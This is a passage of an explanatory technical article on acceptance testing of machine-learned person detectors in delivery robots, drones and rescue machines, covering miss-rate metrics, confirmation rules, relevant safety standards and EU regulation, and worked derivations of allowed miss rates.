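# Acceptance testing of person and object detectors in drones, delivery robots and rescue machines

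## What a person detector does and what its acceptance test decides

A person detector is a learned model that marks people in sensor data, usually by drawing a box around each one and attaching a confidence score. Delivery robots use such models to stop for pedestrians, delivery drones to check the ground before they descend, and search drones to find casualties. Related models mark objects, such as vehicles and traffic signals. Engineers show a neural network many labelled images and adjust its internal parameters until its boxes agree with the labels, rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. Nobody can tell from those parameters which people the network will miss, so finding out requires tests. An acceptance test checks the detector against criteria fixed beforehand, and the result determines whether, and under what limits, a machine may work near people.

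### From camera image to stop

Before a detector processes an image from a pavement robot's camera, software scales the image to the size that the network accepts. This scaling can reduce a distant person to a smudge. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) ran a widely used family of detectors on street video from raised cameras. At the default image size of 640 pixels, each model found at most five people in four images of a scene, so they doubled the size.

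The network then proposes boxes, often several on the same person, each with a score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. In a crowd, this step can also delete the box of a person standing close behind another. The detector discards boxes that score below the threshold, which Taiwo and Ekechi set at 0.25.

Most machines apply a confirmation rule, which accepts a detection only when it appears in enough of the last several images. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image out of four, and assume for simplicity that a miss in one image doesn't affect the chance of a miss in the next. A rule that requires one detection in three images misses the person 1.6% of the time. Requiring two detections raises the miss rate to 16%, and requiring all three raises it to 58%. The benefit of stricter rules is that they reject more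 one-off false alarms, such as a shadow that resembles a person in a single image.

The number of images the rule can use depends on the vehicle as much as on the network. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyses a braking aid that detects No Entry signs for taxiing aircraft and combines 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres a second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. At top speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. The system has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. That is enough time for 12 images at ten a second.

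Many machines also carry a tracker, software that keeps track of an object when the detector misses it in some images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stationary car. A single miss does no harm in this example, but the tracker drops the stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

Everything therefore hangs on whether misses come singly or in runs. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, built a detector that halts a robot arm when a worker comes near. On a deliberately hard set of test images it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, about 25%. They calculate that the chance of missing someone in nine consecutive images falls below 1 in 100,000, provided that the images are statistically independent. Their own examples show why that proviso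 fails: one worker is bending down to tie a shoe, and another is carrying a box that hides most of the body. A worker who is tying a shoe in the first image is very probably still tying it in the ninth. (Their target is also a rate per hour, which nobody can compare with a share of images without knowing how often people come near the arm.)

The last stage in the chain is the planner, the software that chooses the machine's movements. It can stop the machine, make it swerve, alert an operator or let the machine carry on, which is what it does when it receives no detection.

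### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, people label the true boxes by hand and a program compares the detector's boxes with them. Agreement is usually measured by box overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.67. With a shift of 25 pixels, it drops to 0.33. A test that requires an overlap of at least 0.5 accepts the first box and rejects the second, although a robot that only needs to know whether to stop might do equally well with either.

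A hit is a person whom a box matches. A miss is a person who is present but has no matching box, and a false alarm is a box without a matching person. Consider an image with five people in which the detector draws six boxes, four of which match. That makes four hits, one miss and two false alarms:

- recall, the share of people present whom the detector finds, is 4/5 = 0.80;
- precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 4/6 = 0.67.

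The miss rate is one minus recall, here 0.20. Neither recall nor precision depends on where the missed person stood, so missing a child two metres in front of the wheels counts the same as missing a person on the far side of the road.

Precision and recall also depend on the threshold. Suppose the four correct boxes score 0.95, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.34, and the two wrong ones score 0.52 and 0.29. A threshold of 0.25 keeps all six. A threshold of 0.60 removes both wrong boxes and one correct one, so precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.60. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a detector that finds cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A stricter limit on uncertainty removes more wrong detections, but it also removes some correct ones, and the planner never receives those cars.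 A recall figure is therefore of little use to an assessor without its threshold, and scores that average over many thresholds, such as average precision, do not describe how a machine performs at the single threshold it uses.

### Which error does harm

For a pavement robot, missing a person is usually the dangerous error, because the robot fails to stop. A false alarm makes it stop when nobody is there, which is a nuisance on a pavement but dangerous if the robot is crossing a road.

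A delivery drone that misses a person may descend onto them, while a false alarm delays the delivery or causes the drone to abandon it. People are also harder to detect from above, where they appear as mostly head and shoulders. When Taiwo and Ekechi ran their detector on six images from a camera pointed almost straight down, recall was 0.09. Six images is a very small sample, and training on different images might well improve the result, but a good score at street level does not carry over to aerial views.

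With a search drone, both misses and false alarms can lead to a death. If the drone misses a casualty, it flies on, and no collision reveals the mistake. A false alarm sends searchers to a rock or a jacket while the casualty waits elsewhere. If an operator checks each detection before anyone sets out, the team can use a low detection threshold, as long as the operator can keep up.

Errors in detecting objects can also injure people. On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a junction in Tallinn, reportedly on a red light, and collided with a city bus. The driver had braked hard and standing passengers fell; up to nine people were injured, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). They were inside the bus, so even a perfect person detector on the robot would not have helped them. Kaper's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (2026) reported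 Starship's explanation that the robot misread the signal because it was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals were in line. Box counts are a poor measure of this kind of error, because a detector can find a signal and still get its colour wrong.

Glass is also hard to detect, since a camera image of a clean panel shows mostly what is behind it. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters within days of each other, as reported in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Coco announced an internal investigation, as did Serve in a statement in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, but neither company had named a cause. A missed detection is the most obvious explanation,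 though a fault in the brakes, the steering or the planner could also have caused either crash.

### Testing the model, the detection function and the whole machine

Assessors who want to tell such causes apart have to test at more than one level. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from the European standards body ETSI, separates tests of the model, of the pipeline around it and of the complete system.

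A model test feeds stored images to the network and scores the boxes. It costs little to run and is repeatable. Pai points out that a network that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong, and that chance comes from which images it happens to encounter.

A test of the detection function adds the camera, the image processing, the threshold and the confirmation rule, so it is the first test to show the effects of dirt on the lens, motion blur and late images. A whole-machine test also includes the planner, the brakes and the ground under the wheels, and checks whether the robot stops in time.

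Detection results do not translate simply into results for stopping decisions. Taiwo and Ekechi placed simulated stationary robots in recorded street scenes and asked when each should have stopped because someone was within half a metre. In one scene the detector's recall was 0.43. They applied three stopping rules to the same detections. The first uses only sideways distance, so a person far ahead but in line with the robot counts as near. The second uses the true distance along the ground, and the third adds a margin for uncertainty about the person's position.

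| Stopping rule | Danger missed | Time stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| Distance along the ground | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| Distance along the ground, with margin | 15.1% | 11.7% |

All three rows use the same detector, but the share of danger missed varies threefold. The figure in the first row is low partly because a robot that overlooks one pedestrian may happen to stop for another. The robots were simulated and the cameras were fixed high above the street, so the table shows how much a stopping rule can change the outcome, but not how often a real robot would hit someone.

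Two runs of the same whole-machine test can also end differently, because many planners search for a path by random sampling and small differences at the start grow. Wagner described this problem in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation* for robots that share a workspace with people. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and it takes many runs to check that the miss rate is no higher than the rate assumed in the safety argument.

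The natural unit for scoring those runs is the encounter, which is one meeting between machine and person, from the first possible view until they pass each other. An encounter usually covers many images, and a robot may miss the person in half of them and still handle the encounter well. But an acceptance test should count a detection only if it leaves enough distance to brake. Taiwo and Ekechi count a dangerous event as missed only if the robot never stops during it, which would credit a stop at the last instant.

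### Operating conditions and condition classes

A miss rate holds only for the circumstances in which it was measured. The operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the places, weather, light, speeds and people for which the machine is approved. Kurzidem and colleagues specify them in detail, listing illumination, dust in the air, background structures and carried objects, and setting human walking speed at 1.6 metres a second.

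The entry for people needs particular care in public places. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, note that industrial test procedures assume healthy working adults who have been instructed about the risks. Children and old people also use pavements and parks, and they may not know what a robot can do or be able to get out of its way.

A condition class is a part of the operating conditions, such as night or partly hidden people, that assessors test and report separately. The failures that Kurzidem and colleagues found suggest three classes: people partly hidden by an object, people in unusual poses, and people whose clothing, such as a fire protection suit, changes their outline. An average can conceal a high failure rate in one class. If a robot fails in 9 of 900 encounters by day and 11 of 100 at night, its overall failure rate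 is 2%, but its rate at night is 11%.

Starship's robots, for example, had already crossed the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, according to the company's statement in Rhein-Zeitung. That total does not show how many crossings took place in the dark with the billboard lit.

Results reported by class still need an overall figure alongside them, and ETSI recommends calculating it by weighting each test case by how likely it is in use. The 25% miss rate on Kurzidem and colleagues' hard images is a useful warning about hard cases, but it should not be used to estimate the miss rate over an ordinary shift.

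### What makes a test an acceptance test

Engineers run development tests to find out what to fix. They change the model or the threshold, run the same images again and keep the version that scores best. After enough rounds, the score overstates how well the model performs on new images, because the engineers have fitted their choices to the test images. ETSI therefore separates tuning data from final test data, and says that a somewhat independent department or team commonly does the testing.

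Acceptance data should be separate from the training data and should also follow the operating conditions. ETSI's definition instead requires test data to follow the same distribution as the training data, which is the right way to find out whether a model has merely memorised its examples. But if all the training images come from sunny streets, a sunny test set will satisfy the definition without testing the detector in the dark. Taiwo and Ekechi fixed every stage of their chain before they looked at the evaluation data, and evaluated it on pedestrians who never appeared in the tuning data. Both sets still came from the same cameras in the same streets, so the result does not show how well the chain would work on a new street.

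The criteria must also be set before the results are known. In Memmesheimer and colleagues' trials of three service robots, a panel of specialists set the measures, procedures and pass marks in advance. The panel revised them between phases, which is sensible in research, but in an approval a revised pass mark requires a new test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the general form of a criterion: accept if the expected harm per unit of distance or time is below a limit, with a stated confidence. The limit comes from the safety analysis. The criterion includes a confidence level because a learned model will always make some errors, so a single failure does not by itself prove a defect, nor does a run without failures prove safety.

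The assessor can accept the detector, accept it with limits, or reject it. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, discusses the second case, in which a system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs. A robot that passes by day but fails at night could work only in daylight, more slowly, or with an operator watching. Such a limit protects people only if something enforces it, so the assessor must also ask what will take the robot off the street at dusk. A rejected machine goes back to its developers. If they use the test images it failed on to fix the model, those images become tuning data, and the next acceptance test needs new ones.

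## What laws and standards require before use near people

An acceptance test needs criteria fixed beforehand, but the laws and standards for drones, delivery robots and rescue machines supply very few for person detectors. They require manufacturers to assess risks, document their work and sometimes submit it to an outside assessor. They rarely specify what share of people a detector must find.

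Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until a law, a permit or a contract refers to it. However, the European Union publishes references to certain standards, called harmonised standards, and if a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Standards for machinery

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, describes a process in which the designer sets the limits of the machine's use, lists the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces the ones that are too high. The designer reduces them first by changing the design, then with guards and protective devices, and last with warnings. A person detector belongs to the second group of measures. The standard specifies no detection rate, and the manufacturer judges whether the risk has been reduced enough. According to IBF Solutions, a vendor of machine-safety software,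 the draft of the next European edition includes unintended, self-developing behaviour of AI in the risk assessment.

ISO 13849-1 covers the control systems that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker approaches. The designer considers how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine the required performance level, from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

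| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 to 100 million hours |

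These figures are calculated from equipment faults, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that freezes. The standard also sets rules for system architecture, self-checks and software development. If a working camera overlooks a kneeling worker, the figures do not count that miss. A robot could therefore have a level d controller and still miss a quarter of the people in front of it.

IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices, includes a test in which testers place standard test pieces in the protected zone and check that the device responds. This works well for a light curtain because it reacts to any opaque object that is large enough. A learned detector recognises people by their appearance, so a test with a plain rod gives almost no evidence of how it will respond to someone in a rain cape.

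IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers newer kinds of safety sensor, including combinations of sensors. It gives manufacturers a method for showing what a sensor can detect in its expected surroundings, but it doesn't set a detection rate that applies to every machine. Kurzidem and colleagues used it to assign a performance level to the learned part of their robot-arm system. They conclude that the machinery standards as a whole hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and offer little guidance on suitable models or on metrics for showing that AI is safe.

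### Standards for learned perception

Carmakers ran into this problem earlier, and two standards for road vehicles address it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that make a working system behave dangerously. If Starship's account of the Tallinn collision is right, the lit billboard behind the traffic lights was one. Developers then test the system in known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, choosing its value themselves because the standard doesn't specify one, and decide how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it.

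ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to the development of AI components. Kurzidem and colleagues followed its development cycle for their detector. The cycle has five activities:

- define safety requirements for the learned component;
- specify and collect data for training and testing;
- choose and design the model;
- evaluate its performance;
- analyse the failures and reduce their effects.

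Developers repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a structured argument that the system is safe, then assess how confident they can be in it. After the machine enters service, they add what they learn from its operation.

The cycle repeats because nobody can specify exactly what a human being looks like. In practice the training data serve as the specification, and the written operating conditions help show what those data should cover. Kurzidem and colleagues started from the requirement that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a worker must be "improbable". They found this hard to turn into requirements for the model, and thought it impossible to derive a definite performance figure at the start.

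A developer can reasonably adjust the requirement as results come in while developing a detector, but has to finalize it before the acceptance test. Otherwise, the requirement can end up matching whatever the detector happens to achieve.

Neither document binds robot or drone makers. Manufacturers can borrow the methods, but a car's operating conditions don't apply to a machine that moves among pedestrians' legs or views the ground from 50 metres up.

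ISO and IEC are preparing a more general document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It follows ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risk factors and methods. The report distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from a machine that AI controls. If a conventional laser scanner can stop a robot in time regardless of what its learned detector reports, the safety argument does not need to rely on the detector's miss rate, and the manufacturer can avoid a great deal of testing.

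The new specification is not ready for use in acceptance decisions. Part 3, which contains the examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute is helping to write the series, called it the most promising upcoming standard but could not yet apply it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. As of late 2026, manufacturers are preparing for the new requirements, but the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force until that date. Products placed on the market before then in conformity with the directive may stay on sale.

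The regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside a protected enclosure, or to carry devices "intended to detect any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle in its vicinity", or both, depending on the risk assessment. Read literally, "any human" means a recall of 100%. Under the same annex, however, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate for such cases and no test procedure for measuring it.

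Some of its other requirements will make detectors easier to assess. Users must be able to test safety functions where applicable. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying autonomy must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year so that authorities can request them. An autonomous machine with a remote supervision function must not operate while that function is switched off.

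The regulation's classification of a detector determines who must assess it. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that require third-party assessment, two of which concern machine learning: safety components sold separately and learned safety systems built into a machine. In both cases, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the design, the individual unit or the manufacturer's quality system. The notified body must not have designed, made or sold the product, and it must refuse approval if the product fails the legal requirements. When a safety system is built into a machine, the compulsory examination covers only that system.

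Both categories apply to components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Most person detectors stop learning before they leave the factory, so whether the rules cover them depends on how this phrase is read. The certification company Intertek (2025) includes such frozen networks, arguing that their behaviour evolved during training. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that there is no official definition and adopts a working one that also includes models trained before use. Both organisations sell assessments, so they stand to gain from a broad reading. The law firm Gowling WLG also reads the phrase broadly in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), and expects compulsory certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

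The wording of the regulation partly supports a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and it refers to a machine's "learning phase", which a frozen network does not have once it is in use. But a frozen network's misses are just as hard to predict as those of a network that keeps learning, so the broad reading is better on safety grounds.

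The choice between the two readings matters most for detectors built into robots. Cameras sold separately as protective devices for detecting people fall into a different group in the regulation, whose makers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard for AI under the regulation was available in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The maker of a separate camera that uses machine learning would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading. On the narrow reading, however, the manufacturer of a delivery robot with a built-in detector could approve the detector without any outside check.

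The European Commission is writing a guide that may settle the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reported that the Commission had released four chapters, none of them on AI. The editorial group had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions and was still finishing those on autonomous mobile machines. The completed guide will not be legally binding.

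### How the 2026 changes to the AI Act affect detectors

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties for learned safety components in machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

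Two of the duties that the Commission must carry over apply directly to acceptance tests. Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. This is the closest any European rule comes to requiring an acceptance test for a person detector, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

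The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or performance do not qualify. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a person detector that a robot relies on to stop for pedestrians should qualify even if the manufacturer describes it as a navigation aid.

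Critics see the change as a loss of protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that strict requirements are necessary wherever AI protects workers, and calls the removal of machinery from its former place in the AI Act "so concerning". EUROGIP is less critical, noting that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties and that whether they remain effective depends on what the Commission writes. The same regulation also gives AI in other regulated products until August 2028, so the move alone does not explain the wait. But manufacturers of those other products can already read their future duties in the AI Act, while machine builders must wait for the Commission to adopt theirs.

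### Delivery and service robots

Product standards for service robots also focus on process and equipment. ISO published ISO 13482 in 2014 for personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people, and later began revising it to cover service robots more widely. The standard assigns performance levels to functions such as the protective stop, but these have the limitation described above, since a reliable stop doesn't help if nothing triggers it. UL 3300, an American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Manufacturers can have their robots certified to either standard, but neither sets a general limit on how many people a learned detector may miss.

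UL 4600 applies to autonomous products, including those without a human driver, and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The developer must address a long list of topics, including machine learning, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The standard sets no pass mark for performance, so a developer who claims that a detector misses one person in 10,000 has to justify both the figure and the claim that it is good enough. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

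Traffic law or a local permit allows delivery robots to use the pavement. These rules are binding, but they differ considerably in how much testing they require.

| Place | Main limits | Check before use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 500 kg and 15 km/h | 16 test items for the robot | A designated certification body |
| Japan | 6 km/h, 120 cm long, 70 cm wide | Notification with details of the robot and its remote operation | The prefectural public safety commission receives the notification |
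| San Francisco | 3 mph (4.8 km/h), for testing only | Permit application; a human operator within 30 feet | The city's public works department |

South Korea has the most demanding of these checks. Since November 2023, certified robots there have been allowed to use pavements under the same traffic rules as pedestrians. Certification is useful evidence that a robot handled the situations in the test, but it doesn't measure how often the robot will fail to detect the people it meets.

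Japan has allowed small remotely operated robots on pavements since April 2023 if the operator notifies the authorities in advance. An industry association runs a separate safety certification. San Francisco's permit, created by a 2017 ordinance, relies mainly on a person walking close to the robot. Neither Japan's law nor San Francisco's permit requires a specific detection rate.

All three rely heavily on low speed for safety. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot travelling at 15 km/h needs about six times as far to brake as one at 6 km/h. A slow, light robot also does less harm when its detector fails. Limiting speed is a sensible way to protect pedestrians from an untested detector, but it does little to stop people tripping over a robot that has stopped in the wrong place.

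### Drones

Under European drone rules, operators working outside the low-risk "open" category commonly use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which starts with the danger to people on the ground. They derive a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the population density below it. They can lower the class with measures such as a parachute or a route over empty land. The final class and the risk of meeting other aircraft together determine how much evidence the operator must provide. The method aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours.

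A person detector could help an operator claim one of these reductions, because version 2.5 of SORA gives limited credit for observing the ground during flight and steering away from people. SORA does not state what share of people the observer, human or machine, must notice. The national aviation authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Its authorisation is binding, but SORA is only one accepted way to obtain that authorisation, and operators may propose another method.

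The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in 2024. Under this non-binding guidance, applicants should define the operating conditions, choose performance metrics, control the quality of their data and show that the model works on data it has not seen. They propose the required values themselves. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so it fits a detector that alerts a remote pilot better than one that lands a drone unaided. The 2026 regulation may eventually lead to firmer aviation rules, because it extends the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation law.

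In the United States, part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Companies that deliver packages over longer distances have generally used an air carrier certificate under part 135. In August 2025 the FAA proposed part 108, which would replace case-by-case approval of flights beyond visual line of sight with standing permits and certificates. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the agency, and limits on operations would depend on how many people live below. The proposal would become binding only if the FAA issued a final rule.

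Part 107's numerical safety limits for flights over people restrict how badly a drone may injure someone it hits. One category of drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. The limit for another category is 25 foot-pounds, or 34 joules. These limits don't depend on how well any detector works. A heavy delivery drone can't meet such limits, so its safety depends much more on staying in the air and away from people.

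### Search and rescue machines

No binding minimum rate is known for detecting casualties, whether by search drones or by ground robots in collapsed buildings. Safety law mostly covers harm that a machine causes, such as a rescue robot running over a firefighter. Rules about collisions or falling aircraft don't apply when a search drone misses an injured walker, because the drone didn't cause the injury.

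The American standards organisation ASTM, working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a series of test methods for emergency-response robots that covers abilities such as movement and vision. A fire service can use these methods to compare machines under repeatable conditions, but it has to decide for itself what result is good enough.

European law allows faster approval in a crisis. Once the EU has activated its internal market emergency procedures and designated a type of machine as crisis-relevant, a member state may authorise it without the usual notified-body assessment. The manufacturer must still demonstrate that the machine meets the essential safety requirements, and the authorisation must expire by the end of the emergency. A rescue service may therefore receive a robot whose detector no notified body has examined. In that case, the purchase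 contract is the most practical place to state how many casualties the machine may miss, and in what conditions.

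## Deriving the allowed miss rate from the tolerable rate of harm

The rules rarely set a pass mark, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the harm that the safety analysis allows. That harm is a rate, such as injuries per hour of operation, whereas a detector test produces a share, such as misses per 100 images. To connect them, the analyst estimates the number of hazardous encounters per hour, in which the machine will hit someone unless it reacts, and the share of misses that end in injury. Dividing the tolerable rate by both estimates gives the allowed miss rate per encounter. The allowed miss rate per image then depends on how many images the machine gets per encounter and on its confirmation rule.

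### A pavement robot at 2.2 metres a second

The robot in this example travels at 2.2 metres a second, about 8 km/h. All the other values are invented, and a real analysis would need evidence for each of them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of injury | 2 per 100,000 hours |
| Half of it, allotted to missed people | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous encounters | 2 per hour |
| Share of missed encounters that injure someone | 1 in 10 |
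| Allowed misses per hazardous encounter | 1 in 20,000 |

The other half of the tolerable rate covers failures of the brakes, the steering and the planner. Analysts usually make such splits with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harmful event and branches down into the failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them is enough to cause the event. If several failures must coincide, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

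A person standing on the pavement might come into view from behind a parked van when the robot is 4.5 metres away. At 2.2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.66 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to process an image and apply the brakes. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 1.21 metres, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. To stop 0.4 metres short of the person, as the designers want, the robot must start responding by the time it is 2.27 metres away. It reaches that point about one second after the person comes into view, so a camera running at ten images a second supplies ten images.

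Speed has a large effect on this number. At 1.1 metres a second the same robot would get 31 images, and at 3 metres a second it would get three.

The stopping distance also determines which images belong in the test. For this robot, the images should show people between 2.3 and 4.5 metres away, because detecting someone any closer is too late for it to stop. Si, Krini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cars in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*. They give braking distances of 10 metres at 30 km/h and 29 metres at 50 km/h, and suggest scoring pedestrian detectors separately at 10 to 20 metres and at 30 to 50 metres.

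If every image has the same chance of a miss, and the images are independent, the allowed miss rate per image follows from the confirmation rule:

| Detections required in ten images | Largest allowed miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 8% |

These limits are loose for a robot that may miss only one person in 20,000, and they tighten only slightly when the requirement becomes much stricter. Outside a school, the robot might have ten times as many hazardous encounters, which would lower the allowed miss rate to 1 in 200,000. With three detections required, the limit per image would fall only from 19% to 14%. The limits are this loose because the calculation assumes that the images are independent.

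### Pai's limit for an aircraft sign detector

Pai makes the same kind of calculation for the braking aid that detects No Entry signs. The pilot is still expected to look out for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a missing alert as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the detector misses. Because an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, Pai halves this and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002, per taxi operation. (Dividing by the number of signs strictly gives a limit per sign. Pai also mentions an average flight of four hours, but the halving makes no use of it.)

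The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects the sign in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore fails when seven or more images are misses. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

P(failure) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For seven misses there are 792 ways. With p = 0.1 the terms are:

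- seven misses: 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 = 0.0000468;
- eight misses: 495 × 0.1^8 × 0.9^4 = 0.0000032;
- nine or more misses: 0.0000002.

They add up to 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. The chance of failure reaches 0.0002 when p is about 0.124, which agrees with Pai's figure. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the detector must achieve a recall of at least 0.9 in the test. The margin is useful because the chance of failure rises steeply with p. At a miss rate of 0.2, it is 0.0039, nearly 80 times as high as at 0.1.

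The allowed miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. The binomial formula would allow a miss rate of about 0.17 per image if the system required five detections, and about 0.08 if it required seven. An earlier analysis of the same braking aid used the Poisson distribution instead and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections. For those values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 0.0004, twice Pai's limit.

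Pai also requires that misses make up no more than 18.7% of any set of 12 images. That figure is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation, so a detector will often exceed it by chance. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more times in about 11% of sets, although the system would still confirm the sign in nearly all of them. An assessor who applied this requirement to every set would reject a detector that met the safety limit.

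The derivation covers only situations in which a sign is present, the camera works, and nothing else in view resembles a sign. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

Aviation standards assign no failure probability to software because a faulty program fails the same way every time it receives the same input. They require careful development instead.

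A network that has stopped learning is just as repeatable, so Pai defines its failure probability as the total probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × w(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Imagine a detector that misses everyone in a rain cape and finds everyone else. If 1 person in 200 on a route wears a cape, its failure probability is 0.5%. On a wet day, when 1 in 5 does, it is 20%, although nobody has changed the network.

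This definition justifies giving the network a failure probability, but the binomial formula is valid only if the images are also independent. Pai concedes that successive images from a moving camera are not independent, but says the formula is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the system on real, correlated sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong, and concludes that the requirements are the minimum needed.

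The reply is valid for the limit on the whole detection function. If tests on real sequences show that fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed, it doesn't matter how the misses are spread over the images. But the reply doesn't justify the per-image limit. A detector that misses the same one sign in ten in every image, and finds the rest every time, has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and meets that limit. It would still fail on 10% of signs, 500 times the allowed rate. So 0.1 is a reasonable target for developers, but an acceptance test has to count confirmed detections per encounter.

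### Nine images of a worker near a robot arm

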